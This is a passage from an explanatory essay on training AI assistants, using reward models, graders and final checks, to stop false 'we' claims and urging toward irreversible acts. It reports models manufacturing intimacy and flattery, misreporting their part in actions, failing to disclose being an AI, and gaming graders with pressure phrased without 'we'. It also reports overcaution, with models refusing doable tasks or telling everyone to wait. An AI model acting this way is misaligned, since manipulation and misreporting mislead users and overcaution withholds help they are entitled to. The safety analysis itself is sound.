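To make a change that lasts without instructions, a company has to train the model. In one common method, people compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. The company uses their choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives each reply a score. If replies A and B have scores S_A and S_B, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers A is

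1 / (1 + e^−(S_A − S_B))

For example, if the partner's reply scores one point higher than the advisor's, the formula predicts that 73% of people will prefer the partner's reply. The company then adjusts the chat model to produce higher-scoring replies.

Training models on people's preferences can easily make partner language more common. People compare replies as they read them, when "I'm with you" feels better than a question about notice periods, and nobody asks them to judge again later. Huang and colleagues point out that models trained this way can learn to manufacture intimacy, because users respond well to affection and flattery. The thumbs-up ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied had the same weakness.

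A company can correct for this by choosing the pairs carefully. If every preferred reply simply lacks the word "we", the model will learn to avoid the word. If the right answer depends on what the model can do, it has to learn that instead. The pairs might look like this:

| What the model can do | Better reply | Worse reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Only produce text** | "Set an alarm, because I can't write to you first." | "I'll remind you tomorrow." |
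| **Schedule tasks** | "I've set a reminder for eight", after setting one | "I can't set reminders." |
| **Edit the letter** | "We've cut it to one page." | "You've cut it to one page", when the model did the cutting |
| **Send the letter** | "I'll send it if you tell me to." | "We're ready. Let's send it now." |

The second and third rows are there to stop the model from becoming too cautious. Without them, it could get a perfect score by denying that it ever does anything.

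### Graders and last-minute checks

Collecting human judgements is slow, so companies also use *graders*, which are models that score replies against written criteria. A grader for partner language needs the conversation and a record of which tools the model had and how it used them. Without that record, it can't distinguish a true "I'll send it" from an empty promise. The judge in EUDAIMONIA was given only text, which was enough there but wouldn't be enough for grading partner language.

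Graders are also better at some judgements than others. When Huang and colleagues compared their judge with human raters, it agreed with them 97.5% of the time about invented personal details and 87.5% of the time about pronouns, but only 70% of the time about flattery, where the humans agreed with each other 90% of the time. Whether a model has claimed a part it doesn't have is a question of fact, like whether it has invented personal details. A grader will probably be less reliable at judging whether the model is urging someone too hard, because that is a matter of degree, like flattery. This is unfortunate, because urging matters most when the act is irreversible.

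A final check, like the one Tang and colleagues used to rewrite empty promises, can catch what training misses, though it can also make an agent refuse tasks it could do. For an agent, the check has to run before it acts as well as before it replies, because changing "we sent it" to "I sent it" doesn't help the woman if she never told the agent to send anything.

### How the training could go wrong

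A model trained to avoid partner language may still pressure people in other words. "You're ready. You've waited long enough. It's time" contains no "we" and no promise, but it pushes the woman as hard as the partner's reply does. A grader that looked only for co-agency claims would give it full marks, so training would favour it. The criteria therefore have to cover urging in any form, at least before irreversible acts.

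An improvement in one behavior can hide a decline in another. The four newest models in EUDAIMONIA all used less fake human speech, such as "hmm" and "gonna", than the previous model from the same company. But Claude Opus 5.5 failed to disclose that it was an AI 16.3 percentage points more often than Claude Opus 4.7 in conversations where the user seemed to be treating it as a person. A company that trained its model to avoid "we" would need to check whether the model had become worse at admitting what it had done.

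More reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 violated 30.8% of the checks when it answered straight away and 30.9% when it could reason at length first. A model that hasn't learned to treat helping and urging differently won't necessarily start doing so when it reasons for longer.

Behaviour can also get worse as a conversation goes on. Huang and colleagues tested 16 models on later turns of real conversations, counting a check as violated if any of the model's replies broke the rule. GPT-6 Astra's violation rate rose from 19.2% on opening messages to 24.0% on later turns, and Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 30.8% to 64.7%. Each model's two rates aren't strictly comparable, since several replies give a model more chances to fail. But the large difference between the two models suggests that good first replies don't guarantee good later ones. This matters in the woman's case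 because her conversation lasts an hour and the important sentence comes near the end.

OpenAI said that its current models don't yet fully reflect its new spec and that it is exploring new training methods to instil the spec's principles, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

A company could test its own training by running the whole evening many times, with a simulated user who wavers at a quarter to eleven. The model would be able to send the letter in some runs and have no tools in others. The company would record what the model claimed about its part, whether that was true, how hard it urged her, and whether it sent any email without a clear instruction. It should also include users who have good reason to act that night, to check that training hasn't made the model so overly cautious that it tells everyone to wait.
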